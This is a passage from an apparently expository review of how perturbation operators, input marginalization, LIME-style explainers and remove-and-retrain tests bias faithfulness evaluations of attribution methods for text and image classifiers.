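They tested two versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model. They had fine-tuned one on the classification task and used the other, a general instruction-following model, as it was. They measured strangeness by how improbable a text was under each model, and counted an edited text as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of such texts among film-review sentences, with a gradient explainer choosing the tokens.

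| Operator | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (three editors) | 0.4 to 1.1% | 1.4 to 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Unknown token | 0.6% | 97.5% |

Blocked attention and the mask token were the best operators for BERT but did badly on the instruction-following model. The low figures for the fine-tuned model may be too optimistic, because the measure may be less sensitive after fine-tuning. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning removes some of the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text.

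The strangeness of the text also depended on the explainer. For the instruction-following model, deletion produced out-of-distribution text 19.9% of the time when the gradient explainer selected the words, but 81.4% of the time when KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, selected them. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends comparing explainers under identical perturbations. This is sensible but not enough to make the comparison fair, because the same operator may leave much stranger text for one explainer than for another, and the strangeness may raise that explainer's score.

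The choice of operator also changed the ranking of explainers. For the fine-tuned model, all the operators gave similar rankings on the film-review sentences, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.94. For the instruction-following model, the three editors' rankings still had correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 with one another, but only 0.48 to 0.57 with those from the other operators.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the editors' agreement as a sign of reliability. The agreement is some evidence, but all three editors had the same training task and instruction to change the label, so they may share the same errors. The editors also favour explainers that simply mark meaningful words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut that the model uses.

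Whether an explainer beat random selection sometimes depended on the editor. With two of the three editors, no explainer beat random selection for the instruction-following model on news articles. With the third, KernelSHAP did, requiring 37.2% of the tokens to be masked, compared with 39.2% for random selection.

### Answers from memory and reactions to the edit

Even when a replacement is fluent, the model may not use the text. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on language models that explain their own answers, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that perturbation tests are unreliable for large language models because a model may ignore the input and answer from knowledge it acquired in training. For example, it may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed. Rezaee and colleagues similarly attribute the limited effect of removing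 sentences in their biography test to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory.

Suppose a passage includes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris", and the question asks for the city. An explanation highlights "Paris", but masking the word doesn't change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that such a result can count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. That is right if the explanation is meant to show that the model needed the word. But the explanation may still be correct if the model could also have recalled the answer from memory, since editing the passage doesn't remove what the model remembers.

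The tester can check whether the model needs the passage by asking each question without it. If the model gives the same answer, the tester can learn little from masking words in the passage about whether the model used them. Questions where the passage contradicts common knowledge are more useful. If the passage places the Eiffel Tower in Oslo and the model answers "Oslo", the answer must have come from the passage, so a test that masks "Oslo" can detect the model's use of that word.

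Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used this kind of conflict with images, such as a banana that is not yellow. They measured how far each part of the input moved the model towards the answer it would give without the image. When they pooled results from nine models and sorted them by this measure, accuracy was 96% in the tenth that relied least on language alone and 15% in the tenth that relied on it most. So the measure is good at finding answers that ignore the image when image and expectation conflict, but it can't separate their influences when they agree.

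A test can also mislead when the model responds to the edit itself rather than to the loss of the word. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that unnatural text can cause a model to refuse the task, and that machine-written replacements may contain patterns that a model can exploit. If a model refuses to classify a garbled review, the probability of "positive" may fall to almost nothing, but that fall is weak evidence of the missing word's importance. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from changed labels.

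Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) report experiments in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* that support the idea that models react to the traces an edit leaves. They gave texts random labels, edited only the texts with one of the labels, and measured how easily a model learned to tell the two groups apart. Since the labels were random, the edit was the only systematic difference between the groups. They then measured how much accuracy the same type of model lost on edited texts when it was trained without such edits.

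Zhang and colleagues tested four models on eight kinds of edit, including typos, shuffled words and look-alike letters. The edits that a model could learn to recognise most easily also tended to reduce its accuracy the most. They did not test mask tokens, but a mask is about as easy to recognise as an edit can be. This is a correlation, and some edits may be both easy to recognise and harmful to accuracy because they damage more of the text.

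### When a replacement restores or adds evidence

Fluent replacement text makes the input less strange, but its meaning may bear on the label. A language model fills a gap using the surrounding words, which are often enough to infer what was missing. It will probably fill the gap in "The acting is simply ___, and I cried with joy" with another word of praise. This restores the evidence the tester wanted to remove, so an important word looks unimportant. In other cases, the replacement introduces new evidence, such as "awful", and the output changes because of a word that was not in the original.

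Suppose the classifier gives "The acting is simply superb" a score of 0.95, and a language model replaces the last word with these three kinds of words.

| Replacement | Share of draws | Probability of "positive" | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, such as "brilliant" | 60% | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Neutral, such as "adequate" | 25% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Criticism, such as "awful" | 15% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

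The average drop is 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.23. A tester who draws only one replacement word has a 60% chance of concluding that "superb" hardly matters and a 15% chance of concluding that it accounts for almost the whole prediction. Drawing more words makes the average more stable, but it still combines replacements that restore the evidence, remove it and reverse it.

Words from other texts do not depend on the context in the same way, but they can also carry evidence. If the other texts come from the same collection of film reviews, many of their words will express opinions. Basu and Chakraborty found that scores differed by up to 44 percentage points between operators. They warn that replacements from other texts may preserve some of the signal and so make explanations look less faithful than they are. But for GPT-2 on Hindi text, these replacements gave a higher score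 than deletion.

Blind ratings, like those used to check whether an edit alters the meaning, can separate the three cases. For each removed word, the tester draws several replacements, asks raters whether the new text supports the original label, the other label or neither, and reports the average drop for each group. In the example, the average drop for the neutral group is 0.35, which is the best estimate of the effect of removing the praise without adding criticism. If a context allows almost no neutral replacements, as may be the case for "joy" in "I cried with joy", the tester has to remove a longer stretch of text or accept an operator that produces less natural text.

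## How an explainer's own perturbations shape what it finds

Many explainers also work by editing the text. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, LIME deletes many at once, and Pham and colleagues cite a count of at least 25 attribution methods that remove or replace features. These explainers therefore require a choice of replacement operator, just as the tests do. Such an explainer can detect only the dependences that its edits disturb, and it has an advantage in any test that makes the same kind of edit.

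### From edits to scores

Write f(x) for the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label on the text x. A leave-one-out explainer that deletes words computes

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Input marginalization, which appeared in the previous section as an operator for tests, began as an explainer. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed filling the gap instead of leaving it empty. A language model, BERT in this case, supplies a probability p(w) for each word w that could stand there, and the explainer averages the classifier's outputs over those words:

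average = the sum, over words w, of p(w) × f(x with w in place of token i)

score of token i = log-odds of f(x) − log-odds of the average

The logarithm has base 2, so a score of 1 means the odds of the label are twice as high with the original word as on average. The sum includes the original word. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, too many to try in every position, so Pham and colleagues kept the ten most probable, which account for 81 to 92% of the probability on their three datasets.

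LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on many copies of the text with random words missing. Pham and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text. The linear model predicts each output as a constant plus the scores of the tokens present in that copy. The fitted scores minimise the sum, over copies, of weight × (output − prediction)², where the weight rises with a copy's similarity to the original.

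Two invented examples from the section on edit size show how much these procedures can differ. One is the review that praises both the acting and the script, and the other is "The film is not dull". Each has two parts of interest, so there are four versions to run. If all four have equal weight, a part's fitted score is the average output of the two versions that contain it minus the average output of the two that don't. For the acting clause, this is (0.96 + 0.94)/2 − (0.95 + 0.45)/2 = 0.25.

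| Parts | Leave-one-out | Linear fit to all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Acting clause, script clause | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.25, 0.26 |
| "not", "dull" | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.275, 0.025 |

The linear fit finds the two redundant clauses, which leave-one-out misses because it never removes both at once. It also gives "dull" a score near zero, because the word raises the output when "not" is present and lowers it when "not" is absent. LIME gives more weight to copies with little missing, so its real scores would lie between the two columns.

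### Why a predictable word gets almost no score

Suppose a classifier returns 0.95 with the original word and 0.10 with any alternative, so it clearly depends on the word. If the language model assigns the original word a probability of 0.98, the classifier's average output, weighted by the language model's probabilities, is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.933. This is only 0.017 below the original output.

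The drop is a product of two factors:

drop = (1 − p) × (f(x) − average output with the alternatives)

Here p is the language model's probability for the original word. Only the second factor, 0.85 in this case, describes the classifier. The first factor can make the same dependence look large or negligible.

| Probability of the original word | Drop in output |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.017 |
| 0.80 | 0.170 |
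| 0.50 | 0.425 |
| 0.10 | 0.765 |

Pham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of sentences from e-SNLI. The first is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", and the second says the people are preparing cars for racing, so the pair is labelled "contradiction". When BERT predicts one missing word from the rest, it gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628. Input marginalization scores all three words near zero, although they contribute much of the contradiction. The scores stayed near zero each of the three times Pham's team replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers, so they contain no information about either the trained classifier or the randomised ones.

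BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of tokens in film-review sentences, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in the longer MultiRC texts. It assigned these correct guesses an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. Pham and colleagues infer that a typical word BERT guesses correctly can score at most about 0.19.

That ceiling applies to differences in probability, but the method subtracts log-odds, which grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Suppose a classifier returns 0.999 with the original word and 0.10 with the alternatives, and the language model gives the original word a probability of 0.81. The score is then 7.7, which is lower than the 13.1 from averaging over the alternatives alone but still substantial. The flaw is therefore most serious for words that BERT can predict almost with certainty, and for classifiers that are only moderately confident.

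Averages over whole datasets also show that marginalization scores respond to the classifier, but less than scores from plain deletion (leave-one-out). After randomisation, 62% of marginalization scores changed sign on SST-2 and 50% on e-SNLI, compared with 71% and 56% for leave-one-out. Marginalization scores also changed less in size, though on SST-2 they are smaller to begin with.

An equivalent effect occurs in images. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) describes an experiment that covered segments of a picture with either one fixed colour or each segment's own average colour. The average colour hid less information from the classifier, and the difference grew as the segments became smaller and more uniform, because filling a uniform segment, such as a patch of sky, with its average colour barely changes it.

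An obvious fix is to leave the original word out of the average, which would make the drop 0.85 in the constructed case. Pham and colleagues object that the other candidates may have almost no probability combined, so the explainer would again be giving the classifier implausible text. This problem is unavoidable for "hot" in "hot air balloons", because a nearly certain word has no natural alternatives. Removing the whole phrase would be more informative, since BERT predicts each word from the other two.

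Not everyone sees the near-zero scores as a flaw. The score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token could be anything that fits:

score = log [ P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with the token averaged out) ]

Across eight models and seven prompts, the near-zero scores fell mostly on tokens that were easy to predict from the rest of the prompt. The paper treats this as normal, because the missing token adds little that the context doesn't already imply. It treats near-zero scores on unpredictable tokens, which were more common in the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, as a sign of incomplete training.

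This interpretation is more convincing here than for input marginalization, because the model under study also supplies the alternatives. If that model can infer the token, the token is redundant for it. When BERT supplies the alternatives for a separate classifier, the classifier may not be able to infer the token itself.

### Each explainer wins its own test

Kim's group found that input marginalization beat two versions of leave-one-out, which replaced words with zeros or with an unknown token. Their test replaced the top-scored words with BERT's suggestions, much as input marginalization does. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result, then added a leave-one-out explainer and a test that both delete words. Both groups' tests start with the highest-ranked tokens and replace or delete them until 20% have been edited. They measure the area under the curve of the model's output, and a smaller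 area indicates a better explanation.

| Dataset | Edit in the test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Delete | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2 | Replace with BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI | Delete | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI | Replace with BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

The explainer whose edits resemble the test's always scores best. The ranking also reversed on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words. Someone who ran only one of the tests would have seen a clear result and no sign that it depended on the choice of test.

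Part of leave-one-out's advantage follows from its definition. It deletes each token in turn and ranks the most damaging deletion first, so no other explainer can do better on the first step of a deletion test. This guarantee does not extend to later steps, which remove several tokens together, because leave-one-out never tries those combinations. Input marginalization matches its own test less closely, because it averages over ten words while the test inserts only the most probable one. This may be one reason it wins by smaller margins. Pham and colleagues warn that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

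*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) argues that faithfulness measures are often defined by a procedure and so are themselves explanation methods. A deletion test, for example, ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as a deletion explainer does. Comparing the two shows how well one procedure predicts the other's results.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, derive the coupling even for a linear model, whose output is a constant plus the sum of each feature's value times its weight. If two features have values 1 and 5 and weights 3 and 1, setting either to zero lowers the output by its value times its weight, which is 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output, on average, by 0.5 times the weight, which is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A test that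 uses zeros therefore favours explainers that multiply value by weight, as leave-one-out and integrated gradients do here, while a test that adds noise favours explainers that report the weight alone, such as plain gradients.

When the perturbation is noise, ranking features by weight gives the largest change in the output, but the published proof wrongly concludes that it makes the output fall fastest. The noise in the proof is never negative, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Even with this correction, the best order depends on the operator.

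Real image classifiers show similar reversals. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compares three explainers on images of handwritten digits, where lower scores are better. When the test replaced pixels with random noise, plain gradients scored best (20.23) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network's layers, scored worst (25.19). When the test blurred the pixels instead, LRP scored best (19.31) and gradients scored 22.96. Both edits are common in published work. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that, without known correct explanations, nobody can prove that either setting is right, so researchers are free to pick the one that favors their method.

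### Comparisons outside the deletion tests

To avoid the two biased tests, Pham and colleagues also retrained classifiers on texts without the highlighted words, a procedure the next section examines. Lower accuracy after retraining suggests that the explainer found the useful words. They trained five models for each condition on SST-2, where accuracy on intact text was 92.62%.

| Share of tokens edited | Edit | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out | Random tokens |
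|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Delete | 76.22 | 74.59 | 89.22 |
| 20% | Delete | 70.07 | 68.94 | 87.75 |
| 30% | Delete | 66.54 | 67.89 | 85.62 |
| 10% | Replace with BERT | 77.36 | 76.79 | 89.38 |
| 20% | Replace with BERT | 71.56 | 71.95 | 88.23 |
| 30% | Replace with BERT | 67.68 | 67.62 | 85.21 |

Both explainers perform similarly and far better than random selection. Only the first comparison is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.037. If the explainers were equally good, six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 20% of the time. The data give no good reason to prefer either explainer, and the large advantages that explainers had in the earlier tests when their own perturbations were used have mostly disappeared.

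Leave-one-out agreed better with human highlights than input marginalization did on all three datasets. The gap was largest on MultiRC, where leave-one-out recovered 29% of the human-highlighted tokens and input marginalization recovered 6%. This fits the account of predictable words, because single words are easier to guess in long texts like MultiRC's. However, agreement with human highlights is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

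Replacement words from BERT were more useful inside LIME. Pham's team filled the gaps in LIME's perturbed copies of the text with BERT's most probable words, then compared this version with ordinary LIME under retraining.

| Share of tokens deleted | Ordinary LIME | LIME with BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51 | 73.99 |
| 20% | 75.30 | 72.22 |
| 30% | 77.45 | 70.82 |

This is better evidence than a win in a test that changes the input the same way the winning explainer does, because the retraining here deletes words, as ordinary LIME does. The BERT version also won all six comparisons that replaced words, though one by only 0.09 points. A plausible reason is that LIME's copies are very strange because they lack half their words, so making them readable helps more than it would after a single deletion.

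Agreement with human highlights fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A tester who looked only at human agreement would have rejected the version that did better under retraining.

Filling the gaps also brings back a mild form of the predictable-word problem. If BERT restores a deleted word, LIME still records the word as absent. If this happens in half the copies the word was deleted from, the outputs for "absent" come from a mixture of texts with and without the word, and its fitted score is roughly half of what it should be. Scores shrink the most for words that BERT can guess easily.

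### The same coupling in images

The most systematic evidence on operators comes from image classifiers. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) built 40 versions of a perturbation test. They combined five ways of filling the removed regions, from a constant colour to new content from a generative model, with four region sizes and two classifiers. On 100 photographs, the 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the explainers when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first.

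They traced much of this disagreement to the score of a random removal order. A harsh operator ruins the picture whichever regions it hits, so the output collapses even under random removal, and a good explainer can do little better. A gentle operator leaves the output largely intact after most removals, so removing the unimportant regions first barely distinguishes one explainer from another.

Their remedy is to subtract one average from the other:

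symmetric relevance gain = average output, least important first − average output, most important first

For the invented review "The acting is simply superb", the first section gave average drops of 0.10 and 0.42 from a starting output of 0.95. The average outputs are therefore 0.85 and 0.53, and the gain is the difference, 0.32. If an operator lowered every output by another 0.20 regardless of the words removed, both averages would fall by 0.20 and the gain would still be 0.32. Across the 40 versions, the new measure produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring explainers low in the ranking.

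Picard and colleagues tried the same idea with ten operators and twelve explainers and found the rankings about as unstable as before. They attribute the difference to operators that remove more information than any in the earlier set. The subtraction cancels damage that is the same in both directions, but not damage that depends on which regions the explainer chose, and a wider range of operators probably causes more of the second kind.

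Blücher and colleagues also directly measured the advantage an explainer has when the test uses its own fill. They computed Shapley values with four different fills and tested each set of values with all four fills. The explainer with the matching fill had the highest gain in three of the four tests and trailed by only 0.0015 in the other. A mismatch lowered the gain by up to 0.072. The test that filled regions from the surrounding pixels gave these results.

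| Explainer | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, matching fill | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst mismatched fill | 0.40 |
| LRP, which removes nothing | 0.35 |
| One region removed at a time, matching fill | 0.33 |

Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values still score best with a mismatched fill. The table supports them, and it also suggests that the number of regions removed together matters more than what replaces them, since the explainer that removes one region at a time had the matching fill and came last. But changing the fill removes only part of the coupling between explainer and test. Shapley values come from removing many combinations of regions, which resembles the test's removal of regions in growing groups. LRP has no such resemblance to the test, which may partly explain the 0.05 lead over it.

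### Language models as editors

Newer explainers use large language models to write the edited texts. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear fit but not its random deletions. It preferentially masks words that already seem important, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills the gaps without changing any other word. Each explanation uses 20 edited texts. Claude is instructed to preserve the classifier's label in half of them and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. When the aim is a new label, the prompt forbids synonyms for the important words, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor".

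Mihaila and colleagues measured how well the explainers' scores ranked human-marked words above the others, in 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores would get 0.5. This evaluation doesn't perturb the texts, so no explainer can benefit from using the same perturbation as the test.

| Explainer | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
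|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe these as gains in fidelity, but agreement with people measures plausibility. The largest reported improvement over LIME, 135% on ungrammatical sentences, is also relative to a LIME score far below chance. LIME may have ranked the marked words so consistently low because it found something else that the classifier uses, or the comparison may have mishandled the signs of LIME's scores.

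The evaluation of LIME-LLM is also not independent of its perturbations, because the words it tends to mask, such as strong sentiment words, are also the ones that people tend to highlight. The team tuned its prompts on highlights that a language model had written. According to the main text, two people labelled the test texts independently, but according to an appendix, they verified highlights from a language model. If the appendix is right, using these highlights as the standard may favour an explainer that relies on a language model.

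An earlier section described a classifier that learned to associate the director Marta Lind with good reviews. If the masks nearly always fall on "superb" and "moving", her name appears in almost every edited text, and the linear fit has almost no information about how the classifier behaves without it. The explanation would then highlight the sentiment words and look excellent to a human judge. With only 20 edited texts, a few unlucky masks could make the explanation miss her name altogether.

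The choice of language model that writes the edits also affects the result. When GPT-4.1 replaced Claude, LIME-LLM's score on film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578, below the score for integrated gradients. The classifier and the texts were the same, so the change came entirely from the edits. Finding out whether LIME-LLM is more faithful than LIME would require a test whose edits resemble neither explainer's, and the paper doesn't include one.

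### Is one operator right?

One view is that every score is relative to the operator that produced it. Deletion measures the effect of removing a word, while input marginalization measures how much the actual word adds to what the surrounding words already imply. In the constructed case, 0.85 correctly describes the classifier's response to a different word, and 0.017 correctly describes the average effect of replacing the word with the language model's predictions. The scores conflict only if someone treats both as measures of a single quantity called "importance."

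The other view is that some operators are better than others. Picard and colleagues require an operator to remove the information without producing an image that is too unusual for the model. None of the standard image operators they tested met both requirements. They propose computing, for each model, an image that produces almost no activity just before the final layer. What counts as an empty image then depends on the model, so the proposal is partly consistent with the relative view.

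They reject generative fills because these, like fluent word replacements, can restore or add evidence. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow and the dog with snow too. Such a fill works only if the model ignores the background, and whether it does is often what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

Blücher and colleagues are more favourable to generative fills because the original label survived longest with them. This alone doesn't settle the dispute, since the label would also survive if the generator kept restoring the evidence. Their better argument comes from a vision transformer, which can skip the removed regions entirely. Skipping restores nothing, yet it gave outputs and internal activations similar to those with generated fills. Restored evidence was probably a small problem for that model and those randomly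 chosen regions, but it could still be a large one when an explainer specifically selects the snow.

The relative view is stronger, but it doesn't make all operators equally good. An operator that usually leaves the suspected cue in place is unsuitable, whatever its other merits. The choice among the rest can often be based on the intended use. For example, people whose posts were blocked need deletion scores if they will delete the highlighted words, but scores based on natural replacements describe their situation better if they will look for a milder word.

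When a test edits the input the same way the explainer did, it checks how well the explainer estimated its own quantity, which can show whether LIME used enough copies. When the edits differ, the test checks whether the scores still hold if the words are removed another way. A comparison between explainers is fair only if each is tested with the same mixture of matching and different edits. When the explainers allow it, the tester can follow Blücher's design and compute every explanation with every operator, then test each one with all of them. The results for matching operators show the advantage an explainer gets from being tested with its own edits, so a lead in those results alone doesn't justify recommending it in general.

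## Retraining on edited texts, and what leaks through

Ordinary training does not determine how a model will respond to text with words removed, whatever replaces them. One remedy is to train a new model on the edited texts, so that its training includes such gaps. But the new model may learn from the editing itself, and the explanation was about the original model.

### A high score without a better explanation

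Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how little a model's normal behaviour constrains its test scores. They put a BERT classifier inside a wrapper with a second BERT model, trained to detect whether a text is intact, has lost its rationale or consists only of the rationale. For an intact text, the wrapper returns the classifier's output. For a text without its rationale, it returns a probability of 0 for the label the classifier had predicted, and for a rationale alone it returns 1.

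Predictions on intact film reviews stayed the same, with an F1 of 92.4, but comprehensiveness rose steeply. Comprehensiveness was measured by removing the rationale, which was the top-scored 10% of tokens.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness, classifier alone | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 |

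With the wrapper, random tokens score higher than LIME does without it. The paper prints the same random-token figures for a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error. But on two further datasets, random explanations also rose from 0.10 or less to at least 0.75. Hsia and colleagues report that the highlights for intact reviews did not change. This is clearest for attention, which needs only the intact text. LIME runs the model on texts with missing words, which the detector might recognise, so its highlights could change.

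The experiment shows that classifiers that behave identically on normal text can have almost any comprehensiveness score. It does not show that ordinary classifiers have inflated scores, because nobody would build such a wrapper by accident.

### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed training a new model for each explanation method, a procedure they called remove and retrain (ROAR).

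1. Train a classifier and run the explainer on every training and test example.
2. Overwrite the highest-scoring share of each example, such as 30%, with an uninformative value. Hooker's team used the average colour of the pictures. For text, the usual choice is the mask token.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the edited training examples and measure its accuracy on the edited test examples.
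4. Repeat for other shares, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen features.

As in Pham's retraining experiments, lower accuracy counts in the explainer's favour.

Random removal shows why retraining matters. The image classifier ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Hooker's team overwrote a random 90% of each picture's pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most pictures, and most of the fall came from the input being unfamiliar to the first network.

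The main experiment tested 18 explainers on three image datasets, with five networks for each combination of dataset, explainer and share of pixels removed. These are some of the ImageNet results with 90% removed.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Randomly | 63.53% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
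| Squared gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 11.09% |
| Variance of gradients over noisy copies | 10.41% |

At this removal rate, gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random selection on all three datasets, although both had seemed to work without retraining. The methods in the last two rows of the table did far better than random.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted ROAR to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They point out that ROAR can rate a faithful explanation as unfaithful when several words in a text carry the same information. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough for the retrained classifier to recognize a positive review. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the classifier, runs the explainer on it again and then masks the next 10%. Once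 "great" is masked, a faithful explainer should rank "liked" highly.

A percentage score summarises each result. A score of 100 means performance falls immediately to the level the classifier reaches with every token masked, and 0 means the explainer does no better than random selection. For RoBERTa, 23 of the 24 average scores, covering three gradient explainers and eight datasets, were above zero. This looks better than Hooker's results on images, though the recursion may explain part of the difference.

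No explainer was best for every model and task. On the same dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa and −13.9 for an older recurrent network. With RoBERTa, it scored 35.1 on long film reviews but −27.9 on an artificial question-answering task, where plain gradients scored 34.0. How explainers rank on one task is therefore poor evidence of how they will rank on another.

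### The retrained model is a different model

Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that ROAR is still meaningful. They say that if accuracy falls further than it does under random removal, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, either the model did not use those features or other features carry the same information.

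This argument fails for the invented classifier that depends on the name of the director Marta Lind. A faithful explanation highlights her name. When the tester masks the name and retrains, the new classifier learns from "superb" and "dreadful" instead, and accuracy barely falls. Masking sentiment words would lower accuracy far more, because they are informative about the label. An explanation that highlights them would therefore score better on this test, although it is wrong about which words the original classifier used.

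*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) uses two coin flips to prove that ROAR can give an uninformative attribution a better score than a correct one. The label is the result of the first coin. One model depends on the first coin and another on the second, and a correct attribution gives the top score to the coin the model uses. For the second model, ROAR therefore removes the second coin, and a new classifier trained on the first is 100% accurate. A fixed attribution that always ranks the first coin on top contains no information about which coin a model uses, but it makes ROAR remove the first coin every time. Accuracy then always falls to 50%, which is a better score under ROAR.

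ROAR therefore measures how useful the highlighted words are to a model of the same type trained from scratch. The same limit applies to the retraining comparison by Pham's team in the previous section, which showed which words a new classifier needed. ROAR can help show which words in a dataset carry information about the label, but it is at best indirect evidence of why a particular classifier made a decision.

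### When the gaps reveal the label

The new model can also learn from the pattern of removals. For example, reviewers in some collection might put praise at the start and complaints at the end, and a faithful explainer would highlight the word that expresses the opinion.

| Label | Original review | Edited review |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Superb film about two brothers" | "(mask) film about two brothers" |
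| Negative | "Film about two brothers, tedious" | "Film about two brothers, (mask)" |

Neither edited review still contains an opinion, but a new classifier can learn that a mask at the start means "positive" and a mask at the end means "negative". This classifier would be 100% accurate, so ROAR would give a correct explanation the worst possible score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They analyse it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Write C for the label, M for the pattern of removed positions and x′ for the edited input. Then

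I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the label in the edited input, which limits the accuracy a new classifier can reach. The first term on the right is the information the remaining content adds once the pattern is known, which is what the test should measure. The next term is the information about the label in the pattern itself. The last term is the part of the pattern's information that is missing from the edited input.

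Two equally common labels have 1 bit of uncertainty. In the example, the pattern alone determines the label, so I(C; M) is 1 and the remaining words add 0. The masks are visible, so the edited review contains the pattern and the last term is 0. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If a replacement hid the gaps completely, the last term would be 1 and the total would be 0.

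The leak is large in real pictures. Rong's team trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the removal patterns, not the pixel values. With one explainer's patterns, the network was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their remedy is to make the gaps hard to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together.

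To check the effect, they ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the new fill. In a smaller comparison of four explainers with the fixed colour, a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked worst when the important pixels were removed first, but best when the unimportant ones were. Leakage would produce this reversal, because a pattern of removed pixels that reveals the class raises accuracy in both tests, which counts against the explainer in the first and in its favour in the second.

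Retraining also made much less difference with the new fill. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping retraining, and call the resulting test remove and debias, or ROAD. ROAD took 33 seconds per explainer, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Without retraining, the scores come from the original model, so the objection about testing a different model no longer applies.

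### Better agreement is not proof of accuracy

Song and colleagues found that ROAR and ROAD both give better scores to blurry attribution maps. Applying a standard blur to the maps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The blur does not use the model, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model.

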